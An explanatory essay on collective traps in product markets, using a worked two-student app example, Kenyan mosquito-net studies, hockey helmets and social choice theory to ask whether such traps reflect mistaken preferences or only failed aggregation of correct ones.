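# Whether collective traps reveal mistaken preferences or only failed aggregation of correct ones

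## A product people use but would rather not exist

In a collective trap, people use a product because others do, though they would be better off if nobody used it. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe people who feel pressure to use a platform because others are on it, but who would prefer that it did not exist.

In experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students, Bursztyn and colleagues found many users who would want money to give up the app for a month on their own. These same users would pay to have it shut down for a month for everyone on their campus, themselves included.

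Someone who uses an app every day but would rather it did not exist may still be right about what she wants. On this view, using the app is her best option while everyone else is on it, and the mistake is to treat many such choices as votes for the app. Another view is that living among users has distorted what she wants, so her daily use is weak evidence even of what is good for her. Which view is right matters to economists who estimate what free products are worth and to regulators who rely on those estimates. It also matters for value learning, which means inferring what people want or value from data about them so that an AI system can act on it.

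### The terms

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what a person prefers from what she chooses. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that includes Y. The student could have deleted the app but kept it, so by this rule, keeping it ranks at least as high for her as deleting it.

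*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) uses "welfare" to mean what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. It distinguishes two accounts of how welfare relates to preference. On the first, being well off consists in getting what you prefer, at least if the preference meets certain conditions. On the second, which Fumagalli takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, preferences are only evidence of welfare, and they are good evidence when people aim at their own benefit and judge it well. The student's case raises doubts about whether people judge their own benefit well.

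Economists often use the same preference ranking both to explain a person's choices and to advise her. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explanatory economics takes the ranking to govern her choices, while advisory economics aims to help her move up it. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that "preference" has two senses and that welfare economists have treated them as one. If so, the question of whether the student is wrong about what she wants may be two questions.

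An externality is an effect that one person's consumption has on somebody else's welfare. It can be good, as when a new driver on a ride-sharing service shortens everyone's wait. A product's use can also harm people who do not use it, which is called non-user harm. Bursztyn and colleagues list a few ways social media could cause it: non-users lose sight of what their peers are doing, are criticized for being different, or miss important social news.

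A social state, a term from the theory of collective choice, is a full description of who uses the product and who does not. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), mentions a weak definition of an optimum as a social state in which nothing could make one person better off without making another worse off. A conditional preference is narrower than a ranking of social states because it compares only using and not using the product, with everyone else's use held fixed.

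A product has strategic complementarity when the gain from using it rises as more people use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) write a person's utility (a number for how well off she is) as u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she does not, and X is the share of other people who use it. The gain from using it, u(1, X) − u(0, X), can grow with X because using the product gets better or because not using it gets worse. Most earlier work on products of this kind ruled out harm to non-users by setting their utility at zero whatever everyone else did.

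### Two students and one app

Suppose the campus has only two students, Ana and Ben, and the app is free. The table gives Ana's payoffs, with "nobody uses" set at 0. Ben's are the same with the roles swapped. We can measure the payoffs in dollars a month if we assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to each of them no matter who uses the app.

| | Ben uses | Ben stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses** | −2 | −1 |
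| **Ana stays off** | −5 | 0 |

The numbers fill in a table that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) set out in symbols in an earlier draft of the same paper.

If Ben uses the app, Ana gets −2 by using it too and −5 by staying off, so she uses it. If Ben stays off, Ana gets −1 by using it and 0 by staying off, so she stays off. Ben has the same payoffs and reasons the same way.

"Both use" and "nobody uses" are therefore stable, because in either state neither student can do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. The two states in which only one student uses the app are unstable. If only Ben uses it, he would rather quit and Ana would rather join. Both students prefer "nobody uses" to "both use", so "both use" fails even the weak test for an optimum. But Ana cannot reach the better state by herself, because if she quits while Ben stays, she drops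 from −2 to −5.

When Ben joins, the app also gets worse for Ana, whose payoff as a user falls from −1 to −2. But her gain from using it rather than staying off rises from −1 to +3, because her payoff from staying off falls further, from 0 to −5. So the example has strategic complementarity even though no one benefits when others join.

Ana is also consistent, because a single ranking accounts for both her use of the app and her offer to pay for a shutdown. From best to worst, she ranks the outcomes as nobody using the app, only Ana using it, both using it, and only Ben using it. When she opens the app, she is ranking "both use" above "only Ben uses". When she offers to pay for a shutdown, she is ranking "nobody uses" above "both use".

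If Ana and Ben agreed to quit, the agreement would hold, since the payoff of −1 means neither wants to be the only user. If that payoff were +1, each would return to the app as soon as the other left, and the case would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Bursztyn and colleagues called the trap a coordination failure in their 2023 draft and likened it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in their 2024 manuscript. The definition of a collective trap covers both kinds of case.

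The example also doesn't explain how the pair got onto the app, given that neither would have started alone. In the 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues start with early adopters, who like the platform even when it is nearly empty. As more people join, staying off gets worse for everyone else, until people who never liked the idea are better off joining.

### Two measures of what the app is worth

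An economist values a product by comparing using it with an alternative, called the outside option. The product's value to Ana depends on which of two outside options the economist chooses.

Individual surplus is how much more a person values using the product than not using it while others keep using it. When both use the app, Ana's individual surplus is −2 − (−5) = +3, so somebody would have to pay her at least 3 to quit alone.

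Product-market surplus is what a person gains or loses compared with a world where nobody uses the product. For Ana it is −2 − 0 = −2, so she would pay up to 2 to have the app gone for both of them.

The gap between the figures is 5, exactly the harm she would suffer as the only non-user. In the notation of Bursztyn and colleagues, with the utility of a world without the product set at zero:

individual surplus = product-market surplus − u(0, X)

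On this definition, a person is in a trap when her individual surplus is positive and her product-market surplus is negative. Both can hold only if u(0, X), her utility from staying off the product while others use it, is below zero, so a trap requires harm to non-users. If Ana could stay off the app at no cost while Ben used it, she would not accept −2 for using it.

The difference is even clearer for people who do not use the product. Their individual surplus is zero by construction, because they are already at the outside option. When only Ben uses the app, Ana's individual surplus is 0, but her product-market surplus is −5.

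### Where the mistake could lie

The failed-aggregation view holds that each choice in a trap correctly reflects a sound preference, and that the error lies in how choices combine or are added up. Applied to Ana, it makes three claims:

1. While Ben uses the app, using it really is better for her than staying off. The −5 is a true measure of what she would lose.
2. She uses the app because she prefers to, given that Ben does, so her choice is good evidence of that conditional preference.
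3. What goes wrong goes wrong between people. Two sensible choices produce a state that both students rank below another available one, and an observer who adds up the choices as if they measured benefit gets +3 and +3, a gain of 6, where the students have lost 4.

The last claim has two separable parts. The first is how Ana's and Ben's choices combine on the campus, which would leave them stuck even if nobody measured anything. The second is the false total of +6, which is an error in somebody's accounts.

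The mistaken-preference view denies the first claim. It holds that dependence on others distorts the preference itself, so a person's choice shows what she prefers but is poor evidence even of what is good for her. Suppose Ana acts as though being off the app alone would be worth −5 to her, when it would really be worth −1. Using the app is worth −2, so she would be better off by 1 if she quit, even with Ben still on it.

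Ana could also overrate the cost of staying off and still be right to use the app. If the true cost were 3, her real individual surplus would be +1 instead of +3, which is still positive. Using the app would be a mistake only if the true cost were below 2. So evidence that fear of exclusion inflates people's valuations is not enough to show that they choose badly.

The existence of a trap does not settle which of these views is right. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a trap can arise among people with fully rational expectations and no self-control problems. They also allow that the harm to non-users may come from exclusion that would really happen, or from misperceptions and other psychological biases. In either case, Ana would open the app and ask for 3 to give it up.

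Ana's preference may be sound and adding people's figures together may be harmless, but the observer may have compared use with the wrong outside option. The contrast between bad preferences and bad aggregation tends to hide this possibility. Her +3 correctly measures what the app is worth to her while Ben goes on using it, so treating it as the value to her of the app's existence is a mistake even before Ben's figure is added. With the right figures, −2 and −2, addition gives the right total of −4.

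Bursztyn and colleagues identify this error themselves, writing that the standard measure overstates welfare because it uses "an incorrect outside option". In the published version (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), they likewise criticise the standard measures for taking everyone else's consumption as given.

This error is easy to confuse with failed aggregation because Ana has done nothing wrong in either case. To tell them apart, suppose the company redesigns the app so that Ana loses 7 instead of 5 by staying off while Ben uses it. Her individual surplus rises from +3 to +5, but her product-market surplus stays at −2 because her life as a user has not changed. A company could therefore make its product look more valuable, when measured person by person, without improving it. Bursztyn and colleagues give a possible real case in the green bubbles that mark messages from non-iPhone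 users on iPhones. The colour may raise demand for the phone by attaching a stigma to not owning one.

If the failed-aggregation view is right, Ana's use of the app is still good evidence that using it is best for her given that Ben uses it, and the remedy is a way for them to decide together. If the mistaken-preference view is right, her use doesn't establish even that, and finding out what is good for her requires evidence besides her choice. If the problem is the outside option, the remedy is to measure the app's value to each student against a campus without it, then add up the values as before.

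## What a choice reveals when its payoff depends on others

The failed-aggregation view starts with the claim that Ana's use of the app is good evidence that using it is best for her while Ben is on it. The argument for this claim has three premises.

1. Ana has stable preferences over social states. When Ben joins or leaves, she moves from one state to another, but her ranking of the states stays the same.
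2. She judges other people's use correctly.
3. She chooses whatever is best by her own ranking, given that use.

If the premises hold, Ana uses a free app when u(1, X) is at least u(0, X), where X is the share of other people who use it. If the app charges a monthly fee, she uses it when u(1, X) − u(0, X) is at least the fee. So if she pays $3 a month but quits at any higher fee, an observer can infer that the difference is 3. By watching her at other values of X, the observer can also learn how the difference changes as more people join.

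Her choices reveal at most the difference between the two payoffs, so an observer can't tell from them whether both are high or both are low.

### Different welfare behind identical choices

Take any payoffs u, and let k(X) be any amount that depends only on what other people do. Add it to both of a person's payoffs, so that her new payoffs are v(x, X) = u(x, X) + k(X). Then:

v(1, X) − v(0, X) = [u(1, X) + k(X)] − [u(0, X) + k(X)] = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

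The added amount cancels, so someone with payoffs v makes the same choice as someone with payoffs u at every fee and every level of use by others. If everyone's payoffs change this way, the stable states also stay the same, because what each person gains by switching while the others don't has not changed.

The new payoffs do change her product-market surplus. For a user, that surplus is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), and it rises by k(X) − k(0). Since k can take any values, the same choices are consistent with any product-market surplus.

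For Ana, let k be 5 when Ben uses the app and 0 when he doesn't.

| | Original payoff to Ana | Payoff after adding 5 whenever Ben uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use** | −2 | +3 |
| **Only Ana uses** | −1 | −1 |
| **Only Ben uses** | −5 | 0 |
| **Nobody uses** | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, Ana gains 3 by using the app if Ben is on it and loses 1 if he isn't. She therefore makes the same choices in both, and so does Ben if his payoffs change in the same way. "Both use" and "nobody uses" are still the two stable states. But in the first column "both use" is a trap that leaves each student 2 worse off than if nobody used the app, while in the second it leaves each 3 better off. The second app is like a telephone, which is useless to its only owner, useful once a friend has one, and harmless to people without one. An observer with a complete record of when the students opened the app and what fees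 they would pay could not tell which app they had.

Economists who set the non-user's utility at zero are in effect choosing the second column. They subtract u(0, X) from both payoffs, which here means adding 5 whenever Ben uses the app. This leaves every choice about use unchanged, so no such choice can be evidence against the convention. But the convention also rules out traps, which require harm to non-users. So when a study that uses it finds that users benefit from a product's existence, the finding comes partly from the convention.

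The proof depends on Ana treating Ben's use as fixed, which is a bit artificial with only two students. If Ana knew that Ben would quit as soon as she did, she would be choosing between "both use" and "nobody uses". She would quit under the original payoffs, because 0 is better than −2, and stay under the new ones, because 3 is better than 0, so her choice would show which column was right. On a campus of thousands, though, one student's departure hardly changes X, so the assumption is close to true.

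### Mosquito nets in Kenya

Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2024), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, encountered this limit when asking the more practical question of whether a subsidy for mosquito nets does more good than harm. Bursztyn and colleagues cite their work as one of the few studies that do not set the non-user's utility at zero.

Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019) found that households in the Kenyan villages they studied were more likely to buy a mosquito net when more of their neighbours bought one. Their preprint gives two possible reasons. People may like to do what their neighbours do, or they may fear that a neighbour's net drives mosquitoes towards anyone who lacks one. Either reason could produce exactly the same response.

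The effects of a subsidy that puts more nets in the village depend on which of the two reasons applies. If people only want to conform, a household that buys a net gets extra satisfaction from doing what its neighbours do, and a household without one suffers no harm to its health. If people only fear diverted mosquitoes, a household with a net gains nothing from its neighbours' nets, because its own already protects it, but a household without one is worse off than before.

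The model is simple enough to show where the information goes missing. Let π be the share of the village that buys a net. As π rises, the utility of buying changes at a rate α₁ and the utility of not buying changes at a rate α₀. Leaving out price, income and everything else unrelated to the neighbours:

- utility of buying = α₁π
- utility of not buying = α₀π
- gain from buying = (α₁ − α₀)π

A household buys if the gain is large enough, so its decision depends on α₁ and α₀ only through their difference, α = α₁ − α₀. An economist who knows α and the effects of price and income can predict how many nets a village will buy under an untried subsidy. To work out whether the subsidy helps the village, she needs α₁ and α₀ separately. Raising both by the same amount would leave every purchase unchanged, and that common amount plays the same role as k(X) in the earlier proof.

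A bigger sample doesn't solve this. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2022, manuscript version) show that the gap remains even if the economist knows the mathematical form of everyone's utility and how unobserved tastes vary, and even if the village has only one equilibrium. They see the same problem in vouchers that send high-achieving children from a poor local school to a selective one. The children left behind may lose more than the selective school gains, or nothing at all, and families' choices of school could look the same in both cases.

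When neighbours don't matter, the economist can safely set the utility of not buying at zero and use it as a baseline, because a household without a net is in the same position before and after the subsidy. When neighbours do matter, a subsidy that raises π from π₀ to π₁ also changes the utility of not buying by α₀(π₁ − π₀). An economist who still writes zero both before and after assumes this change is zero, even though it is the subsidy's whole effect on a household that goes without a net throughout.

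### What extra assumptions can buy

Assumptions about α₁ and α₀ can narrow the range of possible answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues first suppose that neighbours' purchases never make a buyer worse off and never make a non-buyer better off. Then α₁ lies between 0 and α, and each value in that range implies a welfare figure. The two ends give the lower and upper bounds, and the gap between them widens as α grows and as the subsidy draws in more buyers.

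One more assumption narrows the range to a single figure. The table shows three ways to do this, using 2.2, one of their estimates of α. The unit is a standard deviation of the unobserved differences between households. The last column covers households that do not qualify for the subsidy, so only their neighbours' purchases affect them.

| Assumption | α₁ | α₀ | Effect on households that do not qualify |
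|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' nets affect only buyers | 2.2 | 0 | Buyers gain, others are unaffected |
| The effects on buyers and non-buyers are equal and opposite | 1.1 | −1.1 | Buyers gain, others lose |
| Neighbours' nets affect only non-buyers | 0 | −2.2 | Buyers are unaffected, others lose |

The first row gives the upper bound on welfare and the last row the lower bound. Purchase data cannot show which row is right, since all three predict the same purchases. Researchers can also easily adopt one of these assumptions without noticing. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that Gautam did so in a 2018 study of a sanitation programme, since the study reported single figures for welfare in a model of this kind.

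The formal model implies the middle row if conformity is the only force. In that model, a popular net makes buying more attractive and going without less comfortable, by equal amounts. So a wish to fit in can harm non-users even if nobody worries about mosquitoes. The first row would also require neighbours' nets to give non-buyers a health benefit that exactly cancels this discomfort.

The data come from a 2007 experiment in eleven villages in western Kenya, where malaria spreads year-round. Researchers gave each household a voucher for one net at a randomly chosen price, from zero to 300 shillings (about $5.50), and later checked who had bought one. Randomizing the prices allowed them to separate the effect of price from differences between households.

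Bhattacharya and colleagues then used the estimates to simulate a subsidy that cuts the price of a net from 250 shillings to 50 for households with wealth below 8,000 shillings, about 27% of all households. The predicted share of households buying a net rises from close to zero to around 15% in most villages. The neighbours' influence alone nearly doubles demand among households that still pay 250 shillings.

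If the economist ignores that influence, she finds in a basic version of the model that each eligible household gains about 53 shillings and everyone else gains nothing, an average of about 14 shillings per household. Once she accounts for the neighbours, ineligible households may lose a great deal, because most of them still can't afford a net and the people around them now have one. The range of possible results for the average household then includes zero, so she can't tell from the purchase data whether the subsidy does good on balance.

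That full range also includes cases where neighbours' nets benefit everybody, even people without a net, for instance because the insecticide kills mosquitoes. The model then sets no upper limit on the gain, because neighbours' nets could be worth any amount to buyers and non-buyers alike without changing any purchases.

The estimate of α is rough because it relies on differences between only eleven villages. When Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated data for ten villages with a true α of 2, their estimates were typically off by about 0.8. More villages with varied purchase rates could in principle reduce that error, but they would still not show how α divides into α₁ and α₀.

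We can work out the same bounds for Ana. Her gain from using the app rises from −1 to +3 when Ben joins, so her α is 4. If his joining never hurts her as a user and never helps her as a non-user, α₁ lies between 0 and 4. Her payoff when both use the app is −1 + α₁, so it lies between −1 and +3, with the telephone-like app at the upper end. But in the original example her payoff is −2, which is outside the bounds, because Ben's joining makes the app worse for Ana even when she uses it. This would be odd for a mosquito net but is a common complaint about social platforms, so the assumption that makes the bounds useful in Kenya could make us miss the worst traps on a campus.

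### Testing the premises

The observer could not tell a trap from a benefit even though all three premises held. If one of them fails, the observer may also be unable to learn the difference between Ana's two payoffs.

The third premise fails when people follow a norm that conflicts with their own ranking. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, made this point with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner would do better by her own ranking if she confessed, whatever the other did, but both may refuse because they think it wrong to betray each other. The norm leaves both better off than if each had acted on her ranking, but someone who infers preferences from choices would wrongly conclude that each prefers silence.

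In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of Ana's case, being the only user is worth +1 to her. She and Ben promise each other to quit, and Ana stays off the app because she gave her word, even though she would gain 1 by going back. The observer wrongly concludes that she would rather be off the app when Ben is off it. A norm can also keep someone on an app. If Ana's friends treat leaving the group chat as an insult, she may stay in it out of loyalty even though quitting alone would suit her better. The observer would then infer from her use a positive individual surplus that she doesn't have.

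A defender of revealed preference can reply that the promise is part of the outcome. If breaking it would lower Ana's payoff by 2, then being the only user is worth −1 to her, and her choice matches her preference. This reply works only because the payoff now includes everything that moves her, including what she thinks she owes Ben. A higher payoff then need not mean that she is better off, which is what the observer wanted to know.

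This exchange relies on two ideas of preference, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* compares. In classical utility theory, preference comes first. It has its own content, such as pleasure, and explains choice. In revealed preference theory, choice comes first, and a preference ordering is only a formal way to represent it. On the second idea, Ana can't choose against her preference, so Sen's objection doesn't apply. But both columns of payoffs represent her use of the app equally well, so there is also no reason to call either one her true welfare. The failed-aggregation view needs the first idea because it holds that Ana really does lose by the app's existence, and this leaves it open to Sen's objection.

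The first premise, that preferences are stable, is hard to test by observing choices. Suppose Ana uses the app in term time, when Ben is on it, and drops it in the holidays, when he isn't. An observer who describes her options as "use" and "stay off" will see her reverse her choice between the same two things. The reversal disappears if the options are "use with Ben" and "use without Ben", but only someone who already knows that Ben matters to her would describe them that way. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that, in general, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

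Ana may have a steady preference for being wherever Ben is, or his presence may give her a taste for the app that she loses when he leaves. The first account satisfies the premise, and the second is closer to the mistaken-preference view. Both predict that she uses the app in term time and drops it in the holidays, so this pattern doesn't show which account is correct.

The second premise is about beliefs. If Ana is wrong about X, her choice reveals what she would prefer in the situation she imagines. Suppose every student on campus has her payoffs, and the gain from using the app is −1 + 4X, rising from −1 when nobody else uses it to +3 when everybody does. A student then gains from using the app only if more than a quarter of the others use it. If 10% use it and Ana thinks 60% do, she joins expecting to gain 1.4 but loses 0.6. An observer who assumes she knows the true figure will wrongly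 conclude that the app is worth using at 10%.

A false belief like this can also come true. If every student shares Ana's payoffs and her belief, they all join, X rises to 1, and each is then right to stay. The belief helps explain how the campus got into the trap, but the trap can last after everyone learns the facts. So a finding that people misjudged X when they joined would not show that they are wrong to use the app now.

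Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that households' expectations about their neighbours are correct on average, so their negative result does not depend on false beliefs. False beliefs would make the problem worse. For example, if households expected half as many purchases as took place, an economist using the true figures would estimate α at half its real size.

People can also be right about X and wrong about how it affects them. According to the medical research that Bhattacharya and colleagues describe, neighbours' nets reduce malaria for everyone, and the mosquitoes they divert are less likely to carry the parasite. A household that overlooks this may buy a net to avoid a danger that its neighbours have actually reduced. Even if an economist could measure α₀ from the household's choices, she would be measuring the harm it fears. So the second premise has to cover beliefs about both the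 extent and the effects of other people's use.

### How much of the trouble is a limit of the evidence

Suppose all three premises hold, including the wider version of the second, and consider Ana alone, so that no aggregation is involved. She knows what she wants and chooses well. Her use of the app is still consistent with its existence leaving her 2 worse off or 3 better off. Taking her use as proof that the app's existence is good for her would therefore be a mistake, even with no distorted preferences or faulty aggregation, because her use doesn't show whether her product-market surplus is positive or negative.

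The limit applies only to choices about Ana's own use. She would pay up to 2 a month to have the app shut down for both students if it is a trap, but somebody would have to pay her at least 3 to accept the shutdown if it is the telephone-like app. Her response to an offer to shut the app down for everyone is also a choice, and it distinguishes the two cases when her everyday use cannot. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose surveys that ask people why they acted as they did. These could distinguish conformity from fear of mosquitoes if people know their reasons and report them honestly.

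Better evidence would not get Ana and Ben off the app, since neither can gain by leaving first. It would also leave some room for mistaken preferences, though less than one might expect. The amount Ana would pay for a shutdown depends on how she compares "both use" with "nobody uses", so the −5 she would suffer as the only non-user does not affect it. If she exaggerates how bad it would be to be left out, that casts doubt on her use of the app but not on her offer to pay for a shutdown. Her offer would be mistaken if she misjudged what life on a campus without the app would be like.

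## How correct preferences can add up to a bad outcome

Suppose from here on that Ana, Ben and everyone else on campus know what they want and choose accordingly, and that an economist has correctly measured both surpluses for each of them. "Failed aggregation" could still mean three things. Sensible choices can combine to produce an outcome that everyone ranks below another. The economist can add up the wrong figures. Or people can want different things, so an outcome that is better for some is worse for others.

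### Stuck in an outcome nobody prefers

In 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a stick, *Newsweek* ran a story on why hockey players didn't wear helmets. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quotes a player from the story who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but went without one "because the other guys don't". The player added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green to wear a helmet no matter what anybody said, but Schelling notes that people who watched Boston's games on television knew he didn't.

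According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. They can consistently vote this way and still play without helmets, because the ballot is about what everyone wears, while a player dressing for a game decides only what he wears among bareheaded opponents. Ana can likewise use the app and offer to pay for its shutdown without contradiction.

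How Ana and Ben could get out depends on a single number, the payoff from being the only user.

| | Ana's payoff, coordination version | Ana's payoff, Prisoner's Dilemma version |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use** | −2 | −2 |
| **Only Ana uses** | −1 | +1 |
| **Only Ben uses** | −5 | −5 |
| **Nobody uses** | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability Ana assigns to Ben quitting. In the coordination version, using the app is worth −2 + p to her on average, and quitting is worth −5 + 5p, so quitting is better if p is above 3/4. If something convinces each student that the other's chance of quitting is above 3/4, both quit, and neither has a reason to return. Both have to be convinced, because if only Ana is, she quits alone and gets −5.

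In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, using the app is worth −2 + 3p and staying off is still worth −5 + 5p. Using is better by 3 − 2p, which is at least 1 even if Ana is certain that Ben will quit. She will therefore use the app whatever she expects Ben to do, but a binding agreement can change that. If the students sign a contract that fines anyone who uses the app more than 3, each does better to stay off whatever the other does. A fine of 2 only turns the game into one like the coordination version. Being the only user is then worth −1, which is less than the 0 each gets if both stay off, so an agreement to quit would hold. But "both use" is also still stable, because each gets −4 and would get −5 by quitting alone.

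Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, drew this distinction for games with many players while studying how much a society should save. Hammond (2008) describes the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In the "isolation paradox", each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone cooperated. In the "assurance problem", each person does better by cooperating if everyone else does, and lacks only the assurance that they will. Schelling similarly distinguishes better outcomes that sustain themselves once people expect them from those that require coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to tie people's choices together.

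Schelling doesn't say which kind of case the helmets are, and the *Newsweek* story supports both readings. The player who went without because the others did sounds like Ana in the coordination version. But many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and a player who believes this has reason to take his off even when everyone else wears one. Bobby Hull, a star for Chicago, blamed vanity, which complicates the question because a rule requiring helmets changes what people infer about a man who wears one. As Schelling notes, a player who chooses a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

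Enforcing a helmet rule for a few seasons and then dropping it could show why players had gone without helmets. They would keep wearing them if they had only been waiting for each other, but would stop if each had wanted an edge over the rest. The same test would work for an app after a campus-wide shutdown, provided the shutdown hadn't changed anyone's tastes.

The distinction is easy to overlook. In their 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues write that people in a trap would like to coordinate on not using the product but "cannot commit to doing so". In the coordination version, though, people don't need to commit as long as they believe each other.

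On a campus of thousands, a pact to quit doesn't have to include everyone. Suppose each student's payoff changes linearly between the values in the table above as the share of other students who use the app changes.

| Share of students off the app | Non-users, both versions | Users, coordination version | Users, Prisoner's Dilemma version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 70% | −1.5 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
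| 80% | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.4 |

When everyone uses the app, each student gets −2. In either version, a group that quits together does better than this if it includes more than 60% of students. Schelling calls such a group a viable coalition.

In the coordination version, a pact that covers 70% of students benefits its members, but each would do slightly better by going back to the app. So even this pact needs enforcement until it covers more than 75% of students. Above that level, no member wants to go back, and the remaining users want to leave too. Sen's assurance problem is stricter, since cooperating is best for a person only if everyone else cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, the pact needs enforcement at every size, and users always do better than non-users.

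Hammond explores a way out of the isolation paradox that needs no contract. Some people act as if others will do what they do, even though they don't believe they influence anyone. If Ana reasoned like this, she would compare "both use" with "nobody uses" and quit. But cooperation in a large group can last only if a large enough share of its members think this way, and those who don't will keep defecting.

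### Adding up the wrong figures

Ana and Ben each have an individual surplus of +3, for a total of +6, while their product-market surpluses total −4. Bursztyn and colleagues show that in any population the two totals differ by the total non-user harm.

The +6 adds gains measured against two different states. Ana's +3 compares "both use" with "only Ben uses", and Ben's compares it with "only Ana uses". The campus can't be in both of those states at once, so the +6 isn't the gain from "both use" over any actual alternative. If one student quits, the quitter loses 3 and the other gains 1, for a combined loss of 2. If both quit, they gain a combined 4.

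An economist can make this error even when nobody is in a trap. Suppose "both use" were worth +1 to each student instead of −2, with the other payoffs unchanged from the coordination version. Both would be glad the app exists. Its true value to them would be 2 in total, but adding up their individual surpluses would give 12.

People can also be stuck in a bad outcome even when the market discount rate is the right one for governments to use. Some economists used the isolation paradox to argue that governments should discount future benefits at less than the market rate. They reasoned that people saving on their own put aside less for later generations than they would if everyone decided together. Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, built a three-period model in which the market rate is right whether or not the paradox exists.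 Their result depends on how people in the model care about one another's descendants, but it shows that the paradox alone does not justify a lower rate.

The economist Frikk Nesje shows that if people care about other families' descendants, an economist who ignores this will mistakenly infer from their saving that their preferences are inconsistent over time.

### When people want different things

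Ana and Ben have the same payoffs, so whatever is better for one is better for both. Payoffs can differ in a larger group. Suppose 100 students all use the app, and compared with a campus without it, 60 of them lose 10 each and 40 gain 20 each. Anyone who quit alone would lose 15 by the same comparison, so even the 60 are right to stay. Adding up what each student gains by staying rather than quitting alone would give 60 × 5 + 40 × 35 = 1,700. The correct total, compared with a campus without the app, is 60 × (−10) + 40 × 20 = +200.

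Should the students get rid of the app? The answer depends on the rule they use.

| Rule | Result | Assumption about comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Abolish, by 60 to 40 | Each preference counts the same, however strong it is |
| Largest total | Keep, by +200 | A dollar gained by one student makes up for a dollar lost by another |
| Unanimity | No agreement to keep or abolish | None |

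Majority rule would remove the app even if the 40 gained 2,000 each. The total depends on the size of the gains, but also on how much an extra dollar matters to each student. If it matters over a third more to the students who lose than to those who gain, their 600 in losses outweighs the 800 in gains, and the weighted total favors removing the app too.

Schelling notes that rubella can be a relief, a minor nuisance or a horror depending on who catches it, so the total number of cases means little. But he suggests that a simple total can stand in for a properly weighted one if the weight a person deserves is unrelated to which choice she makes. For the app, the weight would have to be unrelated to whether she gains or loses from it. This would fail on a campus where, for example, the students who lose are mostly the poorer ones.

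Requiring unanimous consent to a change avoids comparing people's gains and losses, but in practice it favours whatever is already there. The 40 can block the app's removal if it already exists, and the 60 can keep it out if the campus is still deciding whether to let it in, even though the payoffs are the same in both cases.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) describes the central question of social choice theory as how to judge what is better for a society whose members differ in their preferences, concerns and circumstances. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking suggests that the theorem may reveal a basic difficulty with judging social welfare from rankings alone.

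A third option on campus shows the kind of trouble that can arise. Suppose the students can keep the app, limit it to weekends or abolish it, and they fall into three equal groups with these rankings:

- keep, weekends, abolish
- weekends, abolish, keep
- abolish, keep, weekends

Two of the three groups prefer keeping the app over limiting it, two prefer limiting it over abolishing it, and two prefer abolishing it over keeping it. Each student's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

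### Could side payments produce agreement?

With only the original two options, payments could bring the 100 students to agree. If the 40 each pay 16.50, they raise 660, enough to give each of the 60 students 11. The 40 are then ahead by 3.50 each and the 60 by 1 each, so everyone prefers keeping the app with these payments to no app. The 60 can't make a similar deal to abolish the app, because they would pay at most 600 and the 40 would want at least 800.

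The best argument for looking at the total is that a positive total means the winners could compensate the losers. Each student can judge whether a deal makes them better off, so nobody has to compare one student's welfare with another's. But if the 40 don't actually pay, the 60 still lose 10 each.

The 40 also have little reason to pay if the app already exists, since the 60 can't afford to buy them out. Even if a rule obliged the 40 to pay, someone would have to identify them. A student who gains 20 would do better to claim that she loses 10, because she would collect 11 instead of paying 16.50. If the payments are voluntary, each of the 40 would rather leave them to the other 39, which puts the 40 in a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own.

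Schelling mentions that when the best total leaves some people worse off, people can take turns or draw lots instead of compensating the losers. These methods help in his model because everyone is alike, so a turn in the worse role is the same for all. They wouldn't help the 60, because they dislike the app every month it exists.

The 60 could still leave together without the others' consent. If the harm to non-users is proportional to the number of users, it falls from 15 to about 6 when only 40 remain, so each of the 60 gains about 4. The 40 keep their app, though it may be duller.

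### How different groups rank the stable outcomes

Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, studies this kind of disagreement in a model with several types of people. For each pair of types, a number measures how strongly one wants to match the other's choices, or to differ from them if the number is negative. Each type also leans privately towards one choice, and each person has her own random taste. Some people will always have extreme tastes, so no equilibrium is better than another for everyone. Volpe therefore compares the average welfare of each type.

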